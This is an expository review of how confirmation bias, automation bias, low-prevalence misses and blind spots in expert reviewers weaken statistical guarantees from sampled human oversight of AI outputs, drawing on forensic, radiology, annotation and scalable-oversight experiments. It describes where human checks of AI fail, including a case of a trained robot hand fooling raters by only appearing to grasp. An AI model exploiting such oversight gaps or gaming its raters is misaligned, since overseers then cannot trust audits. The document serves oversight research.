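# Confirmation bias and blind spots in human expert labelling, and their effect on oversight rate bounds

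## Expert labels, evaluator error and the meaning of an oversight rate bound

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Much of this work is labelling. For example, a radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour, or a lawyer marks a contract summary as misleading, and whoever builds or runs the AI system treats that mark as the right answer. An evaluator is anyone who labels, rates or checks an AI system's outputs, and an expert is an evaluator trained in the relevant field. An expert label is the verdict an expert records on an item. The ground truth is the correct verdict, which the label may not match.

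Experts are expensive and AI systems produce far more than experts can read, so anyone who relies on expert oversight has to decide how much of it is enough. The simplest statistical methods for deciding this assume that the expert's verdict is correct, but experts favour what they already believe and can miss whole classes of error. How much more review is needed for a guarantee that accounts for these mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

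### Labels that train and labels that audit

Developers use expert labels to build AI systems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a common procedure in which people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. Experts can also write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. Casper and colleagues write the feedback step as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the output, H the human, ε random noise and y the feedback. The formula has no term for the ground truth, so the model learns to produce outputs that people similar to H approve of.

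In an audit, an expert decides whether a system's finished work is sound. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes such an audit for g-AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. The AI interviews the patient without giving individual medical advice, then writes a case note and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care doctor reads the case, makes any necessary edits and authorises the message before the patient sees it.

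The oversight rate, q, is the share of a system's outputs that doctors review. If a doctor reviews every output, any faulty diagnosis the doctor recognises is stopped before it reaches the patient. When doctors review only some of the outputs, the audit mainly measures how often the system fails.

A pilot in Utah is designed to lower its oversight rate in phases. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a licensed physician reviews the renewals of the first 250 patients in phase one before they go to a pharmacy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), clinicians in phase two review soon after the AI has issued a prescription, and in phase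 three they check a random sample. Accounts of phase two conflict. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

Its early results also show why a label is not the ground truth. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When they did not approve one, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to figures from Doctronic's own physicians reported by Fierce Healthcare. So two doctors with the same file disagreed on about 6% of recommended renewals. The same AI has a failure rate of 9% if only the first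 physician's verdict counts, or 3% if approval by either physician is enough.

An expert's verdict can also serve as both training data and an audit of the model. A doctor's edits to draft diagnoses, for example, are a natural source of training data. If the doctor habitually makes a mistake, the model can learn it, and the same doctor will then miss it when auditing the model.

### Confirmation bias, automation bias and blind spots

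Suppose a doctor checks AI-written diagnoses. A patient with a long history of anxiety reports a racing heart and shortness of breath, and the draft diagnosis is a panic attack. The doctor has seen the history and already thinks so. The doctor takes the fast pulse as further support and passes over a line about a recent long flight, which should have raised the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence for what one already believes.

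Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. It can occur even when a doctor has no prior opinion about the patient. For example, a doctor may sign a well-written draft because the system has been right all week, although a blood result in the case note contradicts it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appears, from errors of commission, where wrong advice replaces a correct judgement. Expertise is at best a partial defence. In a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

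In practice the two biases occur together, because an evaluator who believes that a system is usually right has a prior belief about each of its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even highly trained judges may assume that a model is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. They are writing about scalable oversight, methods intended to let evaluators judge AI systems that know more than the evaluators do. An evaluator who knows less than the system has good reason to defer to it and little ability to tell when deferring is a mistake.

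Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because people then have a rational reason to turn their attention elsewhere. A long run without trouble can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. This complicates any calculation of how much checking is enough, because evaluators may get worse at finding faults as faults become rare.

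A blind spot is a class of items on which an evaluator, or every available evaluator, cannot detect failures. Suppose the AI never asks patients about medicines bought abroad, so its case notes never mention them. A doctor who works from the note alone cannot catch a diagnosis that is wrong for this reason, however careful and open-minded they are. Other blind spots come from missing knowledge. For example, there may be a metabolic disease that no doctor on the rota would recognise. In such cases the doctor lacks what Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, which they consider a condition of effective oversight.

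Casper and colleagues describe how researchers used feedback from people watching two-dimensional pictures to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. More raters shown the same pictures would have approved it too.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from label to label, regardless of the kind of item, as when a tired doctor misreads a number on one file and reads it correctly on another. Systematic error recurs on the same kind of item. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, random error belongs to ε, while systematic error belongs to H, the human, or to f, the way the human's judgement becomes feedback.

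Taking a majority vote among more experts reduces independent errors but not errors that all the experts share. Suppose each doctor gives the wrong verdict on 10% of files, at random and independently of colleagues. A majority vote of three doctors is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five doctors, the probability falls to about 0.9%. If instead all the doctors are wrong on the same 10% of files, which all involve the same unfamiliar disease, the majority is also wrong on 10% of files, however many doctors vote.

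Agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right. A second opinion exposes many random errors, because these cause disagreement, but experts who share a systematic error will agree on the wrong label. Real errors are a mix of both kinds. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across annotators and that feedback on advanced systems will typically be "biased in unknown ways".

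Two rates describe an evaluator's performance. The detection rate, s, is the probability that an evaluator who reviews a faulty output marks it as faulty. The false alarm rate is the probability that the evaluator marks a sound output as faulty. Both are averages, so they can hide a blind spot. A doctor with s = 0.9 might catch any given fault nine times in ten. Another doctor with the same s might catch every fault except the tenth that come from one disease. A second reading by the same doctor would help in the first case, provided it is independent, but not in the second.

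### The bound for a perfect evaluator

Suppose a hospital's AI system has written N = 10,000 diagnoses, and the hospital wants assurance that fewer than 1% are faulty. A doctor reviews n of them, chosen at random, and finds none faulty. Assume for now that the doctor recognises every faulty diagnosis and never flags a sound one.

If the true failure rate were p, a randomly chosen diagnosis would be sound with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices would all be sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants this probability to be small, at most some δ, so that a system which fails at rate p would rarely pass:

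(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.07, so the doctor must review 299 diagnoses, about 3% of the 10,000. For small p and δ = 5%, the formula is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure of 299 for tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, and credits the zero-failure bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Putting the failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean reviews. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this figure, as does *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) for false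 alerts that AI-text detectors raise on human-written documents. Conversely, n clean reviews support an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/n) on the failure rate. If the 250 patients in Utah's phase one had one renewal each and the physicians had faulted none, the result would have supported a limit of about 1.2%.

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. A million diagnoses also need 299 reviews, which makes q about 0.03%. For small batches the formula slightly overstates the number, because each review uses up part of the batch. An exact count gives 294 reviews for 10,000 diagnoses and 258 for 1,000. Statistical audits therefore seem to take little effort at scale, and an oversight rate means little without the number of outputs it covers.

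A confidence of 1 − δ = 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such an audit with no observed failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, which would require an assumption about how common bad systems are.

The guarantee also depends on how the hospital runs the audit:

- The doctor must choose files at random from the outputs that the claim covers. Sterz and colleagues discuss tools that preselect outputs for review. These may help a doctor find faults, but a clean result on preselected files says little about the rest. Nor are the first 250 patients of a pilot a random sample of those who come later.
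- The doctor must draw each file separately from the whole batch, not in clusters. If one template error spoils fifty files from the same clinic, fifty reviews there carry much less information than fifty spread across the hospital. Faults with a common cause do not upset the calculation when every file is drawn separately.
- The hospital must fix n beforehand. If it would accept one fault among the reviewed files, it needs 473 reviews, and it cannot start with 299, find a fault and simply carry on until the numbers look better. Stopping rules that depend on the results need different statistics.
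- Several guarantees at once cost more than one. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that all of ten disease groups are below 1%, a standard correction divides δ by ten. Each group then needs 528 clean reviews, or 5,280 in all.

Disease groups matter because the failure rate can be low overall but very high for a rare disease. The formula also does not weight failures by severity, so a misspelt drug name and a missed blood clot each count as one failure unless the hospital defines failure more narrowly.

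### What the term covers

Here, "oversight rate bound" means any lower limit on review or expert labelling that a stated guarantee requires, though the term is not an established one. The limit may apply to the number of outputs reviewed (n), to their share of all N outputs (q = n/N), or to the number of expert labels or queries that a training or oversight method needs for its mathematical guarantee to hold.

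The 299 reviews support a claim about how often the system fails, but catch few of the failures. With q at 3%, even a perfect doctor intercepts only about 3% of the faulty diagnoses, and the claim allows for up to 99 faulty diagnoses in 10,000. To intercept 95% of faults by random review, a hospital has to review 95% of the outputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | outputs in the batch | 10,000 |
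| n | outputs that evaluators review | 299 |
| q | oversight rate, n/N | about 3% |
| p | failure rate that the guarantee rules out | 1% |
| δ | highest acceptable probability that a system failing at rate p passes | 5% |
| s | detection rate | 1 |

A bound is more conservative than another if it allows for evaluator error by demanding more review, or by promising less for the same review. The calculation above makes no such allowance, because setting s = 1 treats "the doctor found no fault" as if it meant "there was no fault". Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, drop this assumption when they plan how many records of AI test runs to inspect. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes 59 clean records if graders catch every flaw, and 119 if they catch half. Doubling the work is tolerable, but the guarantee holds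 only if the graders have some chance of catching each kind of flaw. For flaws in a blind spot, s is zero, and the audit is certain to come back clean whatever the failure rate.

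## Experiments on experts who are given a hint before they judge

The figure of 119 reviews for graders who catch half of all flaws was calculated as if the detection rate, s, depended only on the graders. Experiments on trained people suggest that it also depends on what they have heard or expect before they look. These experiments usually keep the evidence the same and change a hint, such as a detail about the case, a colleague's verdict or an AI system's answer. Much of this work comes from forensics and radiology, and a good part involves no AI.

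### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match before it proved false. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used that mistake as a hint. They recruited five fingerprint examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, who did not know the Mayfield prints. For each examiner, they took a pair of prints from old case files that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who did not know about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their pair, said it was the FBI's false match, and asked for a verdict based on the prints alone. The examiners had agreed to be tested covertly within the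 next year but did not know that this was the test.

One examiner called the prints a match again. Three now called them a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample, and the hint was extreme, since the whole profession knew that the FBI's match was wrong. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw old prints again without a hint, so it does not show how often examiners change their minds without one.

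*Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) added that comparison and used more ordinary hints. Six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Four pairs came with no case information, and the other four came with a detail that pointed away from the earlier verdict, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

| Earlier verdict | Case information | Trials | Changed verdicts |
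|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suggests a non-match | 12 | 4 |
| Non-match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Non-match | Suggests a match | 12 | 0 |

Only two of the six examiners were consistent throughout, and five of the six changes concerned pairs that other experts had rated as difficult. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17% of their verdicts (4 of 24) when given misleading information. But they also changed 2 of 24 verdicts when given no information. If the hints had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the six changes fell among the trials with hints. Taken alone, this experiment is better evidence that examiners are inconsistent than that everyday case details sway them.

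Examiners given no hint reversed one of six difficult earlier matches, which makes the Mayfield result harder to dismiss as chance. If one in six is the normal rate, at least four of five examiners would reverse a match by chance about 0.3% of the time. Even if the normal rate were one in three, this would happen about 5% of the time.

Hints do not always make verdicts worse. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) describes an experiment on examiners who check a colleague's conclusion. A control group had no context, another group saw a report that prompted a conclusion, and a third heard the conclusions of an internationally known examiner who presented the case as his own. Experts who had heard a conclusion gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong answers than the control group. The context affected laypeople more. Greater caution still hurts oversight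 when there is a fault to catch, because an evaluator who cannot decide has not caught it.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showing an influence of confirmation bias. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to fingerprint work, though the count does not measure how large it is.

Ambiguity seems to matter more than the field. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, 27 students compared pairs of prints. Before some of the pairs, they read about violent crimes and saw photographs of victims. The stories made no difference when the prints were clear. When the prints were ambiguous, the share that students called a match rose from 47% without a story to 58% with a violent one, and to 66% when the words "guilty" and "same" were also flashed briefly on the screen. All the students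 went through the conditions in that order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the rise.

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes the examiner's task in a way that explains this pattern. Two prints from the same finger usually look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the two ranges of similarity overlap, so an examiner needs a threshold for how much similarity is enough to call a match. Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones. A confession can lower the threshold without changing how well the examiner sees the prints, and the verdict then changes only for pairs that were already close to the threshold.

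The same model applies to an evaluator of AI outputs, who needs a threshold for how suspicious an output must look before they mark it as faulty. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but also lowers s.

### Rare faults and missed cancers

An evaluator's expectations can act as a hint even if nobody comments on the case. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms knows that almost all of them are normal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

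People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other laboratories have replicated the finding many times.

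In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working hospital. They gave fictitious names to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, then added them to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session.

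The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that chance could explain. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory session, the readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed that the patients were real. A cleaner comparison is hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require each radiologist to read thousands of normal scans.

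The hospital figures only partly fit the usual explanation, which is that searchers raise their threshold when targets are rare. If suspicion levels for healthy and diseased scans follow bell curves of the same width, a change of threshold that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With 50 healthy scans, the gap may be noise, or radiologists in the clinic may have been somewhat worse at telling healthy and diseased scans apart.

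Searchers may also stop looking too early. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of missed cancers to searches in which the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer. That paper reports that feedback on eye movements did not help. Other remedies have done little better:

- Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. As *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms.
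- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known targets was no better than having two people screen each scan.

A detection rate measured on a test set full of faults is therefore probably too high for auditing a system that rarely fails. A hospital that tested its radiologists in the laboratory session would have estimated s at 0.88, when the figure in the clinic was 0.70. These experiments do not establish whether the low-prevalence effect is as large for people who read text as for people who search images.

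### AI answers that come first

An AI suggestion is a more specific hint than a base rate because it gives an answer for the item being judged. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing ratings attributed to an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the very experienced about 46%.

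Experience helped, but the very experienced group had only five members, and even they gave wrong ratings more often than not. A wrong rating on such a scale can be off by a single step, so it does not always mean a missed cancer. The experiment also does not show what each radiologist would have thought without the suggestion. Some may have given up a correct opinion, while others may already have leaned towards the wrong answer and taken the AI's rating as support.

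Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) recorded that prior opinion in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff, most of them with more than ten years' experience. They estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages again for the same images with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on the rest.

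Rosbach and colleagues compared pathologists' estimates without AI, the AI's predictions and the pathologists' final estimates. They selected judgements in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and all three numbers erred in the same direction. Among these, the gap between the AI's prediction and the final estimate grew by 0.61 points for every point between the AI's prediction and the pathologist's estimate without AI. Pathologists stayed closer to the AI when it was closer to their own earlier view.

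That looks like confirmation bias, but a pathologist with no such bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the pathologist always gives the AI's number a fixed weight w:

F = (1 − w)B + wA

Subtracting both sides from A gives:

A − F = (1 − w)(A − B)

With w = 0.39, the gap between A and F is always 0.61 times the gap between A and B. For example, suppose the pathologist's own estimate is 45%. If the AI predicts 55%, the final estimate is 48.9%, about 6 points from the AI's prediction. If the AI predicts 75%, the final estimate is 56.7%, about 18 points away, even though the pathologist gave the AI's prediction the same weight.

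Rosbach and colleagues therefore estimated the weights separately for cases where the AI's estimate was close to the pathologist's own mistaken one and cases where it was further away. A pathologist who always deferred to the AI, or always discounted it, would give its estimate the same weight in both groups.

| | AI within 15 points of own estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 78 | 139 |
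| Weight on own earlier estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average share of the distance moved towards the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Pathologists gave the AI more weight when it agreed with their mistake, and they were also more confident in those wrong answers. This is evidence for what the paper calls false confirmation, where an expert's error and a similar machine error reinforce each other.

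The size of the effect is less certain. When A and B are close together, it is hard to separate their influences statistically, and the more direct measure, the share of the distance moved, differs by only 0.06 between the two groups of cases. The groups also differ in more than distance, since the AI always erred in the same direction as the pathologist in the close cases but could be right in the distant ones. Nobody judged the images twice without AI, so the experiment cannot show how much second estimates would have changed without it.

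Giving more weight to advice that agrees with one's own view can be reasonable, because two independent judges who reach the same number are more likely to be right. But an AI system trained on expert labels is not independent of experts, and on images that mislead both, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

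Pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second timer, with the image blurring after three-quarters of the time had passed. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it seemed to weaken it, because the slope, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. A simpler explanation is that pathologists merely deferred more to the AI under pressure, which would produce the same change. In the formula above, a slope of 0.65 corresponds to a fixed AI weight of 0.35, and a slope of 0.56 to a weight of 0.44. The share of the distance that pathologists moved towards the AI did rise, from 0.49 to 0.55. This is reasonable evidence that time pressure makes pathologists defer more, but little evidence that it makes them less prone to false confirmation.

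### Suggested labels in annotation

Companies and researchers often speed up labelling by having a model propose a label, which a person then accepts or changes. Whether this makes the labels worse depends heavily on how often the proposals are wrong, and some experiments barely test the effect of that error rate.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 social science students to label tweets about pandemic measures. Students who saw suggestions from a model trained on expert labels gave the expert label on 91% of the test tweets, compared with 71% for students who saw no suggestions. Agreement among the students rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.78 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

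However, 97% of the suggestions on the 60 test tweets were right, so only about two were wrong. The test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, which was only 68% accurate on expert-labelled tweets held back from training. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweets would have scored higher than the students who read them.

There is some evidence that the students read the tweets. They accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so their trust did not increase. But the tweets outside the test set had no expert labels, so it is unclear whether the students rejected the right suggestions. The paper also cites several earlier studies that found no measurable bias when domain experts worked with suggestions.

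*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers were not experts, but experts had established the correct figures. Each worker saw ten tables. The first three suggested figures were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong, counted towards the results.

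Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules in the instructions. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show whether they missed errors because they deferred to the suggestions or because they did not understand the rules. The distinction matters for an audit because a warning about automation bias would not help people who cannot apply the rule.

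Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong did not change how much workers trusted later ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no clear difference. Some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others.

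Attitudes to AI predicted performance more consistently than the experimental changes did. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey, but it suggests that enthusiastic reviewers would have a lower s than sceptical ones.

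Both papers measure individual accuracy, but suggestions also change how different labellers' errors combine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that labelling errors are more systematic with suggestions and more random without them. They add that agreement between labellers can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. A suggestion can therefore raise average accuracy while removing much of the benefit of a majority vote.

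### Judging first, hiding information and revealing it in stages

If experts judge before they see the AI's answer, their first verdict is independent of the AI, which is useful if someone records it. Their final verdict is less protected. Physicians in Rosenbacke's study had already judged the case when the AI confirmed their mistakes, and they kept the mistakes. The pathologists had also formed an opinion beforehand, although two weeks had passed and they may have forgotten it. Experts who judge first have less reason to adopt the AI's error outright, but the AI can then confirm what they already believe, even if it is wrong.

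A small observation in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) bears on the order of viewing. Three researchers checked whether explanations of "features", which are patterns of activity inside a language model, fitted the text passages that activated those features. Three other language models had written an explanation for each feature, and the software displayed the phrases on which the explanations agreed.

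Two of the researchers formed their own hypothesis from the passages before reading the consensus. The third read the consensus first and later overrode three of their own labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees. In one case, the consensus phrase was "missing". The researcher searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the explanation.

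Kim and colleagues recommend that software make people look at the evidence first. That is sensible, but one person's habit is weak support for it. The researchers chose their own order of viewing, and a different person might have changed the same labels. The anchored researcher's manual labels also did no worse than the others', scoring 0.65 compared with 0.60 and 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the paper's authors had compiled the reference set used for scoring with help from a language model.

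Another remedy is to hide information that could bias the expert. Some crime laboratories now do this, according to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, so that a fingerprint examiner sees only the prints. Critics reply that context makes decisions more accurate. If a suspect was in custody during the crime, the print probably belongs to someone else, and an examiner who knows this will be right more often.

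A court may also hear about the custody record or the confession. If the examiner has already used that information to reach a conclusion about the prints, the court counts the same fact twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a statistical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant case information lowers the threshold, which markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person.

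An audit of an AI system has the same weakness. If a doctor passes doubtful diagnoses because the system is usually right, the reviews that find no error reflect what the doctor already believed about the system and add little evidence that its failure rate is low. A reviewer who ignores the system's track record is more useful for estimating that rate, even if knowing the record would make individual verdicts more accurate.

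Few experiments have directly tested the effect of hiding information from examiners. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, examiners without case information changed 2 of 24 verdicts, and examiners with misleading information changed 4 of 24, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion. In the 2009 verification experiment, the control group received no context and made more errors than the groups that had heard a conclusion. The case for hiding information therefore rests more on the need for independent evidence than on demonstrated gains in accuracy.

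Developers of AI tests have begun to adopt the principle. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) discusses automated scanners that search records of AI behaviour for problems such as refusals. Developers check a scanner against a sample of records that people have labelled. The paper advises that these people should ideally not know what the scanner found or what result the researchers expect. It presents this as good practice and does not test it.

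Some hints are impossible to hide. The radiologists in the hospital study knew how rare cancer was without being told, and an evaluator of AI diagnoses has to see a diagnosis to judge it. But the evaluator can write down their own diagnosis from the case note before seeing the AI's.

In staged disclosure, the expert records a verdict on the bare evidence, then sees further information one piece at a time and records any change. Fingerprint research offers some support for this. Schiffer and Champod reported in 2007 that neither case information nor the presence of the suspect's print affected how many details examiners marked on a crime-scene print. A later study suggested that the two together do influence the comparison that follows. If so, it makes sense to fix the list of details before the examiner sees anything else. None of the experiments described here compares the accuracy of staged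 verdicts with that of verdicts reached with all the information available from the start, so the main proven advantage of staging is a record of which piece of information changed the expert's mind.

### How far expertise protects

Only two of these experiments directly compare people with different levels of experience. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion about twice as often as the least experienced. In the 2009 fingerprint experiment, context affected experts less than laypeople and made the experts more cautious. Expertise seems to help, but four of five examiners in a group averaging 17 years' experience still abandoned a correct match.

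The threshold model suggests why the protection is partial. Training makes more cases clear, and hints have little effect on clear cases. Difficult cases remain, and experts are most likely to be wrong on these even without a hint. This is consistent with the studies that found no measurable bias among expert annotators, because bias would have few chances to show if most suggestions were good and most items were within the experts' competence.

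It is harder to say how much s would fall in a real audit. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the cases in the mammogram test and 57% of the scored emissions tables. A deployed system may fail in 1% of cases or fewer, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that evaluators would then catch a smaller share of the failures. People also try harder when the stakes are real, which could raise that share, although the radiologists who missed 30% of cancers believed they were treating real patients.

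The tasks were also short (ten tables or 20 images), so they cannot show what happens to an evaluator's trust after months with a system that is almost always right. *Bias in the Loop* found no effect from the first three suggestions, but that is little evidence about months of use. These experiments also hardly test the effect of fatigue from heavy review loads.

In most of these tasks, a careful person could have found the right answer from the evidence provided. Seven of the cancers missed in the clinic were visible to all six radiologists in the laboratory session, and the examiners had previously matched the same fingerprints correctly. An evaluator who knows less than the AI system has no such earlier judgement to rely on.

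## Experiments on people judging a model that knows more than they do

In these experiments, researchers give people questions outside their field and an AI adviser that answers such questions better than they can. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can tell when a participant should have overruled the adviser.

These experiments need the adviser's own accuracy as a baseline. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a person who accepts every answer scores 75% without exercising any judgement. Questioning the adviser or researching its claims improves on its answers only if people then score above 75%.

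### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. For the first, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whatever questions they liked, and then gave final probabilities. The researchers had already tested the model on every question, and they chose each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly. They told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

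Participants chose the right answer 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a detection rate of 38%. Given the overall score, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model had got right, so their false alarm rate was about 18%. This means they introduced about 100 mistakes, more than the 72 they corrected.

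With two possible answers, overruling the model means choosing the other one. If the model fails at rate p, and evaluators have detection rate s and false alarm rate f, overruling raises accuracy only if

p × s > (1 − p) × f

When the model is wrong a quarter of the time, s has to be more than three times f, but in this experiment it was about twice f. When the model is wrong 1% of the time, s has to be more than 99 times f, so an evaluator who catches 90% of faults must wrongly reject fewer than 0.9% of sound answers.

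Accuracy is a poor measure of an auditor, however. A person who accepts every answer would score 75% here but detect none of the wrong answers, and would report a failure rate of zero when the true rate is 25%. The participants scored lower, but they rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, so their judgments gave some information about where the model failed.

The 38% probably overstates the participants' skill. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found 20 in which the model changed its mind and argued for the correct answer. Four participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one consulted an outside source, one already knew the answer and six learned nothing useful. In the other 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Those 40 are 21% of the cases in which the model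 was wrong.

### Arguments for both answers

Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read two short arguments it had written, one for each answer. Earlier research had found that considering the opposite view can reduce confirmation bias.

Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's original answer than those who did not. Recchia and colleagues measured movement in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a participant gave to an answer. The average shift was 1.07 for people who read both arguments and 1.60 for the others, which would move someone who started at 50% to 74% and 83% respectively.

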